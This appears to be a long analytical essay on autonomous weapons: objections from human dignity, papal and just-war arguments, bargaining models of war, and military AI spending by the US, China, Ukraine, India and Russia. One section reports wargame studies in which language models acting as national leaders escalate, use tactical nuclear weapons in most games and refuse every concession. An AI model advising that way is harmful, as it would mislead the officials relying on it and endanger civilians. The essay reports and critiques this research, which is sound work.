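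These examples are too different from the raid. If the state obeys the ban on torture, the suspect is not tortured, and if the minister obeys the court, the air force does not shoot at the passengers. But the army will attack its targets whether or not it uses the machine. If it refuses to use the machine, six civilians die, and the only other difference is how the enemy soldiers die. It is hard to see how one could justify this to the civilians' families.

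Sparrow objects to the comparison, arguing that an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by saying that others kill three. That is true of negligent killing, but the four civilians might die by accident in a lawful attack. Sparrow also gives little weight to civilians' preference for the more accurate weapon, because people who must choose between two threats have not consented to either. Their preference is still good evidence of which threat is worse for them.

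Heyns has a better reply elsewhere in the article. An army might be able to use an anti-personnel mine lawfully in a particular place, but the risk of misuse is so high that a general ban is right, and the same could be true of autonomous weapons. But this argument is about consequences, so evidence could refute it.

### Whether dignity is the right objection

Asaro and Heyns both say that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, but critics complain that the word is too vague. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, points out that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, tested two meanings of the word in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post that does not express the organisation's own position. If dignity is a value that comes from people's ability to choose for themselves, every weapon that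 kills people attacks their dignity. If it is a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but by the same reasoning, dying of a bacterial infection would be one too. Pop recommends leaving the word out of the debate until those who use it agree on what it means.

Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, agrees that autonomous weapons are against human dignity but adds that chemical and nuclear weapons are too. She also discusses the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who thinks autonomous weapons most threaten the dignity of civilians living under them. Constant dread of an unpredictable attack could violate that dignity, much as torture does. Piloted drones can cause the same dread, as they have in Kherson. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that autonomous weapons might be preferable if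 they made killing more humane.

Sharkey wants campaigners to use several arguments together. The ones she finds most convincing are that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and lack the understanding to judge proportionality. These make the case for a ban depend on technical limits, which was safer in 2019 than it is now. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends the opposite strategy, arguing that objections based on protecting civilians are vulnerable to "technological fixes" and imply that machines may kill combatants as long as civilians are unharmed.

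### Sparing soldiers danger and guilt

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue on moral grounds that soldiers' lives matter. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026) quotes a co-founder of Foundation, a company developing robot soldiers, as saying there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". He sells the robots, but the argument is serious. Protecting soldiers does not require autonomy, though, because a remotely controlled robot also keeps its operator out of danger, as Asaro notes about remote weapons in general.

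Autonomy could, however, spare people from killing. Semafor cites a philosopher who said in 2022 that robots would save young men and women from bearing "the moral burden" of war. Heyns thought someone should bear that burden. In his view, a society that lets machines kill in its name gives up some of its dignity, because its members no longer make moral choices or answer for them. Both views are partly right. Sparing a 20-year-old pilot from trauma is good, but if killing troubles no one on the side that does it, the people who order it have one less reason to stop.

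### Pope Leo XIV and just war theory

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a letter that sets out the Catholic Church's teaching). In its main sentence on weapons, Leo writes that people may not leave decisions about lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that they require "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026).

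The wording goes further than a ban on autonomous weapons. "Opaque" could cover a program like Lavender if the officers who approve its targets cannot tell why it chose them. "Self-aware" seems to exclude an officer who approves targets out of habit. But the sentence concerns lethal force, so it hardly applies to a gun that shoots down uncrewed drones.

Leo also criticised just war theory, the Christian tradition that sets conditions for going to war and for fighting it. He wrote that people had too often used the theory "to justify any kind of war" and that it "is now outdated". He recommended dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness as better ways to resolve conflicts.

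Charles Stimson, a lawyer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, replied to this in *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order* (2026). He argues that "the abuse of a doctrine does not refute the doctrine", just as counterfeit money is no reason to abolish money. He thinks the theory's conditions should apply before and during a war, and that leaders abuse them when they use them to justify a decision they have already made.

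Stimson agrees with the Pope about machines. He wants humans to approve lethal targeting decisions and commanders to be able to abort an attack. In a shorter article published in August, *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory*, Stimson (2026) repeats that algorithms have no conscience, do not understand mercy and cannot bear guilt. He says the Pentagon's directive expresses the same principle, but his own rules are much stricter.

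The Washington Examiner column uses just war theory to support the Pope's conclusion. It holds that a human must judge who is a civilian and how much force is proportionate, but does not explain why an accurate machine could not do so. It is more persuasive on whether military advantage justifies using these weapons. The columnist admits that refusing them could put the United States at a disadvantage, but argues that the bombings of Dresden and Hiroshima also achieved military goals, which did not make them right. The columnist also wants the law to protect service members who refuse, on grounds of conscience, to deploy autonomous weapons.

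### How wide a ban each argument supports

The table shows what each version of the objection would condemn if one accepted it.

| What makes the killing wrong | Drone that hunts soldiers | Weapon that hunts crewed tanks | Gun that shoots down uncrewed drones | Officer who approves a machine's list in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No considered human decision | Yes | Yes, if the search is long or wide | No | Yes |
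| No possibility of mercy | Yes | Yes | No | No, because the officer can refuse |
| A person treated as data | Yes | Probably not, because the data describe a vehicle | No | Yes |
| Most people see it as contempt | Yes, if they do | Depends on public opinion | No | Depends on public opinion |

None of these arguments supports a ban on every autonomous weapon, because some destroy only machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that other objections, such as the threat to peace and global stability, also apply to non-lethal weapons. People can also reject a total ban without believing that the weapons respect dignity. Perišić (2025) finds that many opponents of such a ban prefer other solutions, and considers whether a requirement of meaningful human control could bring the two sides together.

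When an autonomous weapon destroys a tank, the crew die without anyone having chosen them, just as soldiers in a trench would. The arguments from human decision and from mercy therefore also count against autonomous weapons that target tanks, which the ICRC would restrict but not prohibit. Only the argument about data clearly supports the line that Guterres and Spoljaric draw at machines that target people.

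The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Under one, the software did not reduce the three people who died to data, because it had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks. Heyns, however, thought bystanders were even more clearly reduced to objects than the people a weapon was aimed at.

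## Whether AI makes wars easier to start and harder to stop

Heyns and his critics disagree about how armies may kill people in a war already under way. Guterres and Spoljaric also warned that autonomous weapons make it easier to wage war, but they gave no reasons. The *Foreign Policy* essay that called for traceable responsibility had given some on 14 August, eleven days before their warning. It assessed military AI using just war theory, which requires, among other things, that force be a last resort.

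According to the Dutch summary by Welingelichte Kringen, the argument begins with the soldiers, money, equipment and support at home that a political leader can lose by going to war. Drones and autonomous weapons put fewer of a country's own soldiers in danger, which lowers the political risk of attacking. AI also finds targets and compares military options faster than people can, which removes the time they might use to doubt a decision, check the intelligence or think about civilians. Leaders who believe they can strike quickly, accurately and without heavy losses may then give up on diplomacy too early. According to the essay, this could happen even if AI does make attacks more accurate.

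According to the Dutch headline, AI also makes wars harder to stop. The summary contains little support for this beyond a warning that a recognition error or an automatic counter-attack could escalate the fighting before diplomats or commanders can intervene.

Michael Ferguson, a US Army major, had argued in *Ghost in the Machine*, which the Texas National Security Review published in March 2025, that machine wars would be "easier to start, harder to finish". He quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote in 2021 that military AI could make it harder to manage escalation and end a war. Ferguson's own evidence is historical. Ancient Athens could attack by sea without much danger to its own people, and came to think that no other kind of war was necessary. The United States launched at least 108 air strikes in Somalia between 2017 and 2019, and Americans barely discussed them.

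### Two claims with different premises

AI makes wars easier to start only if leaders expect it to reduce their side's casualties and care enough about that reduction for it to change their minds. They have less reason to expect fewer casualties when the enemy has similar weapons. Russia and Ukraine both use huge numbers of drones, and soldiers on both sides still die at the front. Ferguson adds that an enemy who cannot reach the soldiers may attack civilians instead, including the people who build the weapons. In July 2024, US and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill the head of a German arms manufacturer supplying Ukraine.

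Autonomy also matters less to this argument than the essay implies, because remote control already protects soldiers. Autonomy mainly adds scale, since one person can launch far more autonomous drones than they could fly remotely. Jamming also does not stop autonomous drones.

Wars could become harder to stop for other reasons. A government can fight for longer if few families are bereaved or if its army can replace its losses cheaply. Weapons that retaliate automatically might break a ceasefire that both governments want. All of this could happen in a war that was difficult to start, so evidence for one claim does not support the other.

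### The bargaining model of war

Political scientists often treat war as a failed negotiation, an approach many trace to a 1995 article by James Fearon. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides would normally do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. Researchers who take this approach try to explain why the two sides sometimes fail to agree.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and the stronger one would win a war with probability 0.6. On average, war gives the stronger country 60, minus its losses from fighting. If those losses are 20, it prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40. The weaker country expects 40 minus the same losses, or 20, so it will let the stronger one have up to 80. Any settlement that gives the stronger country between 40 and 80 is better for both than fighting. If new weapons reduce each country's losses to 5, the stronger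 one holds out for at least 55, and the weaker one concedes no more than 65.

| Cost of war (stronger, weaker) | Least the stronger country accepts | Most the weaker country concedes | Range of settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 points |
| 5, 20 | 55 | 80 | 25 points |
| 5, 5 | 55 | 65 | 10 points |

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, so at least one exists as long as war costs anything at all. Cheap weapons therefore do not cause a war by themselves. Something else has to go wrong, but when war costs less, a smaller problem can be enough.

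The two governments may disagree about who would win. For example, the stronger country might put its chances at 60 percent while the weaker one thinks they are only 45 percent. If each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, the weaker country will concede up to 65 and the stronger one wants at least 40, so they can still agree. If each would lose only 5, the weaker country will concede no more than 50 and the stronger one wants at least 55, so no settlement satisfies both. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) reaches a similar result for a government and rebels who divide resources without knowing exactly how well armed each will be. When war is less destructive, less uncertainty is enough to break the peace.

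AI could make such disagreements more or less common. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, whose work Lin-Greenberg discusses, argue that drones reduce them by revealing an enemy's preparations. But although a satellite can count tanks, it cannot show how well a drone's software recognises them, so two governments could look at the same 10,000 drones and reach very different conclusions about how the drones would perform in a war.

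Peace can also fail because a country expects to become weaker. Suppose the 100 is at stake this year and again next year, and a war now would settle both. A declining country has a 70 percent chance of winning now but only 30 percent next year. If it fights now, it can expect 70 percent of 200, or 140, minus the cost of war. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and about 30 next year, when its rival will be stronger. At a cost of 20, fighting is worth 120, so it would do better to accept a deal worth 130. At a cost of 5, fighting is worth 135, more than any offer this year can match. The rival might promise to be generous next year, but nothing would hold it to the promise. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) derives a general condition of this kind, under which peace requires the declining country's cost of war to be high enough. A government that expects its rival to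 have a much better autonomous force in two years might reason the same way.

If only the stronger country has the new weapons, the more likely result is blackmail. Suppose it holds 50 of the 100 today and expects to get 60 by fighting, before subtracting its losses from the war. If those losses are 20, fighting is worth 40, so it leaves things as they are. If the weapons reduce them to 5, fighting is worth 55, and it can credibly demand more. The weaker country would rather give in than fight, unless it thinks the threat is a bluff or fears that one concession will lead to another. If it gives in, autonomous weapons could do a lot of harm without starting a war.

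The model treats each country as a single decision-maker who bears all the losses of war. The essay in *Foreign Policy* is about leaders who bear only some of them. Autonomous weapons may reduce the deaths that lose a leader votes while leaving the destruction much the same, so a war can be ruinous even when the leader who starts it expects to lose little.

### Casualties, drones and retaliation

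Many researchers have found that people are more willing to use force when it does not endanger their own side. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies of US presidents, national security officials and the American public, all of whom were more likely to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. But approving a drone mission is a much smaller step than approving a war. Lin-Greenberg also cites researchers who think casualties matter less to the public than an operation's purpose and chance of success.

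Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, recruited national security professionals for wargames in which an adversary shoots down a US military aircraft, and asked them to plan a response. The aircraft had a crew in some games and was a drone in others, but the scenario was otherwise the same. He then checked the results with a survey experiment on military officers. In *The Remote Revolution*, Vercesi (2026) reports from a talk Lin-Greenberg gave in February that every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, while no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes. Vercesi does not give the number of teams, so the result may rest on only a few games.

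Real incidents fit the pattern of states retaliating less when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Donald Trump made a similar point at the time, saying, "We had nobody in the drone." But he approved a strike on Iran before calling it off, so the absence of a pilot gave little assurance against escalation.

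The results support a narrower version of "easier to start". In a book also called *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Leaders take more risks with drones because the risks are smaller, an effect he calls moral hazard, and their rivals react less angrily. Whether drones lead to more wars depends on the size of each effect. Suppose ten confrontations between crewed aircraft each carry a 5 percent risk of war, or 0.5 wars on average. If drones triple the number of confrontations, the average falls to 0.3 if the risk drops to 1 percent, but rises to 0.6 if it drops only to 2 percent. According to the publisher's description, the book's findings "prove conclusively" that drones are less destabilising than people think, which is too strong a claim for evidence from wargames, surveys and a handful of cases.

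Players in the wargames showed restraint after losing a drone, but that is also weak evidence of how a country would respond to a drone that kills people. If an autonomous weapon attacked a barracks by mistake, the other side would have dead soldiers to avenge, and might not believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

### Escalation at machine speed

The essay's warning about speed covers two situations, one of which is weapons responding to each other. For example, a border drone could misidentify a patrol boat and fire, the other side's defences could fire back automatically, and both governments could learn about it only after the fourth or fifth exchange. This is plausible, but neither the Dutch summary nor Ferguson cites a case of it happening. Speed can also prevent escalation, as when automatic defences against mortar shells spare a commander from having to fire back at once.

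In the other situation, leaders rely on AI for advice. Officials may ask a language model to assess a crisis or list their options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 wargame experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models make military and foreign policy decisions for imaginary nations. All five escalated, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

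Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found much more nuclear use. He had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear superpowers through 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, the models announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases a random accident built into the simulation turned a lesser attack into a full one.

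GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline fixed the turn on which defeat became final but did not give the model less time to think, so this result does not show that speed is dangerous. Payne also notes that the scenarios varied with the deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected a similar result but did not get it. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and found ways to avoid war, even after one state received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers suspect that AI players escalate because of the goals a game gives them, not because of any built-in tendency.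 They cannot rule out other explanations, because they ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

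That seems to contradict Payne partly because his percentages are for whole games and Jensen's are for single decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 1.9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn would use them in about a quarter of such games. This is still far below 64 percent, so the design of Payne's games probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

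The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues put the same question to a model five times, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so a leader who wanted a particular answer could probably get it by asking again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked in Japanese than in English.

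These experiments show that current tests cannot establish how a model would advise a government in a crisis, which is a good reason not to rely on one. They do not show that AI advice would start a war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a wargame has no real casualties or angry allies.

*The Prompt War* (2025), an experiment relevant to the essay's point about precision, tested how strongly AI recommended military intervention under different circumstances. The chance of victory and support at home mattered most. Military, economic and humanitarian losses mattered less, and were not enough to fully stop the model from recommending intervention. An adviser like this would be most dangerous if it overestimated the chance of victory, as human advisers often have. In 1964, Pentagon planners wrote that a bombing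 campaign in Vietnam "would be conducted rather swiftly", at a tempo they could adjust as needed.

### Deterrence and stronger defence

Cheaper weapons also help the country under attack. In the bargaining example, a stronger country that held 50 was tempted to fight when its losses from war would be only 5. If the other side's drones reduce its chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent, the war is worth 35 to it, less than the 50 it already holds. Whether AI makes wars easier to start therefore depends largely on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, which may differ between a land border full of drones and a surprise raid on an airfield.

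*First They Came for the Others* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an aggressor with more than one possible target. In the model, attacks generally become more likely as their cost falls. But below a certain cost, the targets defend each other, and the risk to one of them can drop sharply.

Automated retaliation might also prevent some wars. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because humans had less control over them. A threat isn't a bluff if a machine has fixed orders to carry it out, even if a leader later changes his mind. But that reduced human control would be disastrous after a false alarm.

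Defence and deterrence are better arguments against the claim that AI makes wars easier to start than against the claim that it makes them harder to stop. If drones make it hard for either army to advance, a sensible government is less likely to attack, but a government that attacks anyway may end up in a stalemate.

### Why wars last longer

Drones are cheaper to replace than the weapons they substitute for. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the cost of an Iranian Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000 and a ballistic missile at about $1 million to $2 million, and both cost far less than the interceptors that stop them. A country could build 2,600 to 6,500 Shaheds for the price of the Global Hawk that Iran shot down in 2019. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, according to an estimate that Ferguson quotes, and its president responded by planning to make a million the next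 year.

A government that can replace its army's losses can hold out for better terms. Suppose it thinks another month of fighting has a 30 percent chance of improving its settlement by 10 points and will otherwise change nothing. The average gain is 3 points, so it will fight on if it expects the month's losses to equal 2 points and make peace if it expects them to equal 5. If both governments expect to gain more than they lose, the war continues, even though they cannot both be right.

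But armies also run out of soldiers, who are still needed to hold the trenches. Ferguson mainly argues that wars between equals use up large numbers of soldiers whatever machines they have. Cheap drones also help a weaker country avoid defeat. If they have kept Ukraine in the war for longer, the alternative may have been an earlier defeat, which few Ukrainians would have preferred.

Ferguson's argument about public pressure has a similar weakness. He writes that fewer deaths on a country's own side can reduce the demand to end a war, but also that the public might still come to reject a long stalemate between machines. The two-decade US war in Afghanistan fits the first possibility, but American soldiers were dying there throughout.

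Automated weapons could also make a ceasefire harder to keep. A drone searching for targets without a radio link cannot be called off, and a sea mine may stay active for months. A strike after the ceasefire begins looks like a violation, and the other side may retaliate. Armies can reduce this risk by putting timers on their weapons and recording where they sent them. Defences that fire back automatically are harder to deal with, because an army that switches them off is exposed if the enemy breaks the ceasefire.

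Researchers who study the length of wars mostly point to causes other than AI. *Why Are Wars Increasingly Difficult to End?* (Rand, Rose and colleagues, 2026) covers 21st-century wars in general. Gideon Rose's leading explanation is that countries are more interdependent, so more outsiders have a reason to help the losing side keep fighting. Dafna Rand, a former US assistant secretary of state, says that wars now tend to end in pauses or frozen conflicts instead of victories and settlements. She gives Gaza, Iran and Sudan as examples, and points out that Washington and its partners often cannot agree on what victory means, a problem that better software would not solve.

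Counts of wars do not settle the question either. *How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict* (Dodwell, 2026) cites the latest Global Peace Index, which recorded 61 active conflicts involving states, the most since the Second World War. According to the index, AI will make things worse by "lowering the marginal cost of lethality". But the index also shows that 119 of 163 economies have become less peaceful since 2008, and most of that period came before armies used AI on any scale.

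The war on Iran comes closest to what the essay in *Foreign Policy* describes. The United States attacked from the air, using Maven to speed up its targeting. More than eight months after the first strikes, Rand still called the conflict "the current war". Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that air power failed there even with AI's help. He also says that it failed "yet again", and the earlier failures happened without AI, when governments were already overestimating what bombing could achieve. Evidence is missing about the decision itself, such as whether Trump or his advisers expected a quick war because of what the software could do.

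## Military AI spending by the United States, China, Ukraine and India

Governments are buying more military AI. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that "a race towards greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway", but did not say which countries were in it. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) also attributed to them the claim that many countries are developing AI-driven weapons, which is probably true but is not in their text. Common Dreams' *'Risks Have Intensified'* (2026) linked their appeal to American, Chinese and Russian drone programmes and to a US request for nearly $55 billion.

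Defence budgets and drone spending are easy to mistake for spending on autonomous weapons. Most of a defence budget goes on things like salaries, ships and fuel, and most military drones are flown by human pilots. No major military power publishes a total for weapons that select their own targets. The amount a government requests from its parliament may also be very different from the amount it receives.

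### The United States

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October. More than $70 billion of it was for drones and defences against them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The largest share, $54.6 billion, was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon set up this office in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific.

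Common Dreams described the request as a 24,000 percent increase in "autonomous weapons funding". The percentage is correct for the group, which received only $225.9 million in 2026, but the description is misleading. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said that $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (moving supplies under attack). Much of that could pay for trucks or for drones with human pilots. The percentage also covers only one small office. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion that officials sought for autonomous systems across the whole department in 2026. The new request is about four times that amount, although the two categories may not match exactly.

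Congress is unlikely to approve most of the money. The administration put $1 billion of the group's funding in the ordinary budget and the other $53.6 billion in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reports that none of the spending bills in Congress included the reconciliation money. The House version, summarised in the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*, has $1 billion for the autonomy group and $1.4 billion for a task force that defends against small drones.

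After the Democrats won the midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. On 23 November, Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time for one. Coons expected a total defence budget closer to $1 trillion. Congress had still not settled the ordinary budget for 2027.

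If the $1 billion survives, the group will have more than four times its 2026 budget but less than 2 percent of what the administration wanted. Its director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said in September that he feared losing momentum (Breaking Defense, *‘Truly concerns me’*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants a separate command for autonomous warfare, but its start-up money was to come from the same reconciliation bill (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, 2026).

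Marks told the same conference that all the group's systems are classified, so its purchases are hard to identify. Hurst described the group as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software for coordinating them, and leaves many of the resulting programmes to the army, navy and air force. Marks wants common controls and training. At a camp in Alabama, he had found one special forces unit exercising with six to eight systems, each requiring different skills. He would like the whole force to settle on one or two.

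Better-known programmes include the air force's collaborative combat aircraft, jet-powered drones being developed to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small attack drones in bulk. Software is a separate, older expense. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, finds that Pentagon contracts with companies specialising in AI have grown exponentially since Project Maven began in 2017. Palantir and Anduril, a maker of autonomous aircraft, account for the most growth.

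In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

A defence bill that a Senate committee marked up in June would require autonomous weapons to have a means of intervention and a fail-safe, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, according to the Arms Control Association. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, but criticises the bill for not explaining what human judgement looks like when AI helps plan an attack.

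US policy on autonomous weapons may matter more than the budget. Tan writes that some US weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The Pentagon could increase its use of autonomy in those weapons by changing a rule, without buying anything.

### China

In March 2026 China announced a defence budget of about 1.91 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion), 7 percent more than the year before. The government does not say how much of this is for AI, drones or autonomous weapons.

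Even China's total military spending is disputed. SIPRI estimated it at $314 billion for 2024, after adding items that the official figure leaves out, such as the paramilitary police and some military research. The Pentagon estimated between $330 billion and $450 billion for the same year. That range spans $120 billion, more than twice what the US autonomy group requested, so a very large Chinese AI programme could fall within the margin of uncertainty.

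Estimates of military AI spending rely on contracts. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI-related contracts in procurement notices that the Chinese military published in 2020. Scaling up from these, they estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment, or about 1 percent of the official defence budget at the time. The method misses secret contracts and researchers' salaries, and the data are six years old. In 2026, a US official told Congress that China was investing "upwards of $300 billion" in energy and computing for AI, the Lokmat Times reports. The contract-based estimate is better evidence of military spending, because the larger figure covers national infrastructure, most of which presumably serves civilians.

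The rest of what outsiders know comes largely from displays. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces showed several models of drone that could fly into battle alongside fighter jets without a pilot, according to The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*. The parade did not reveal how many of these drones China has, whether they work, or whether people or the drones themselves would choose the targets.

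China says it aims to build an "intelligentised" military, one that uses AI throughout, from planning to logistics. In a 2021 position paper, its diplomats said countries should keep weapons under human control. But at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, China declined to sign a non-binding declaration that called for risk assessment, thorough testing and training. The United States also declined, though it had endorsed the results of two earlier summits, as UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use* reports.

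### Ukraine

Ukraine signed the declaration in Spain and has the most pressing reasons to automate. Its 2026 budget set aside about 2.8 trillion hryvnias, or roughly $66 billion, for defence and security, more than a quarter of the country's economic output. The government does not publish a separate figure for autonomy. In early 2025 the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, three times as many as in 2024, nearly all of them to be flown by human pilots.

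Ukraine funds development through Brave1, which gives grants to start-ups, arranges tests such as the trial of terminal guidance, and runs an online market where army units order equipment directly. Units earn points for strikes they can prove with video, and spend the points in this market. The scheme directs more orders to drones that hit their targets, and also produces a large supply of labelled footage.

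That footage may be worth more than the grants. According to a summary by the Ukrainian broadcaster 2+2, Financial Times columnist Gillian Tett argued in September 2026 that the West should hurry to catch up with Ukraine, which has millions of frames of real combat footage for training AI. Much of the data passes through Delta, software that combines drone video, satellite images and sensor readings into one picture of the battlefield. Like Maven, Delta mainly helps people choose targets, but engineers can use the same footage to train a drone to find a truck by itself. Money for decision support can therefore also advance autonomous weapons without being labeled as spending on them.

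Foreign governments pay for part of this. Under an arrangement Denmark began in 2024, donors buy weapons for Ukraine directly from Ukrainian factories, many of which could make more drones than Kyiv can afford. In September 2025 the European Commission promised €6 billion for drones, from a loan repaid with income from frozen Russian assets. American aid is less certain. The House defence bill for 2027 contains no money for the Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative, the Pentagon fund that buys weapons for Ukraine, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary*. The summary is partisan, but readers can easily check this claim against the bill.

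Ukraine's shortage of soldiers drives its interest in ground robots. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that the robots have mostly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded. Ukraine now wants to arm more of them to relieve its increasingly outnumbered infantry, but has made limited progress. Officially, a human still decides on each strike.

### India

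India's defence budget for the year starting in April 2026 is 7.85 trillion rupees, roughly $85 billion, about 15 percent more than the original budget for the previous year. After setting up a Defence AI Council and a project agency in 2019, the defence ministry earmarked only 1 billion rupees a year specifically for AI projects, about $12 million at recent exchange rates. The armed services and state-owned companies also pay for AI within other programmes, so the total must be higher, but India does not publish it.

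Drones became a higher priority for India after it fought Pakistan for four days in May 2025. India attacked Pakistani air-defence sites with loitering munitions, including the Israeli Harop, which was developed from the Harpy and normally has an operator watching through its camera. Indian officers said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night. Many were unarmed, and India suspected Pakistan was testing Indian defences and making them waste ammunition.

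General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, said that July that India could not fight with outdated weapons. He also said it could not depend on imported technology for important missions, because a foreign supplier can run short and an enemy may know what the equipment can do. The ministry had already signed 13 emergency contracts worth about $230 million for loitering munitions, small drones, drone detectors and other equipment. Reuters quoted an estimate from an industry association, whose members sell drones, that India might spend $470 million on drones over one to two years, about three times the earlier rate.

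None of this is evidence that India is buying weapons that select their own targets, apart from the radar-hunting kind it has owned for years. Its officials say humans should remain responsible for the use of force. Dawn reported in 2025 that, according to Amnesty International, India prefers national guidelines or existing law to a new treaty.

### Russia

Russia budgeted about 12.9 trillion roubles for national defence in 2026, roughly $160 billion, and keeps much of the detail secret. In November 2025 it made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. The New York Times, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that US officials thought Russia was ahead in building factories that could produce advanced drones. The computers in the drones over Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars each, which suggests that Russia does not need a large research budget to experiment with autonomy.

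| Country | Whole defence budget | Best figure for AI, autonomy or drones | What that figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.5 trillion requested for 2027, perhaps $1 trillion in the end | $54.6 billion for the autonomy group, of which $1 billion is in the House bill | A request, mostly unlikely to pass |
| China | About $275 billion announced for 2026 | More than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment | An outside estimate from 2020 contracts |
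| Ukraine | About $66 billion budgeted for 2026 | 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 | A purchasing plan, mostly for piloted drones |
| India | About $85 billion budgeted for 2026–27 | About $12 million a year for AI projects | An earmark that leaves out other programmes |
| Russia | About $160 billion budgeted for 2026 | None published | |

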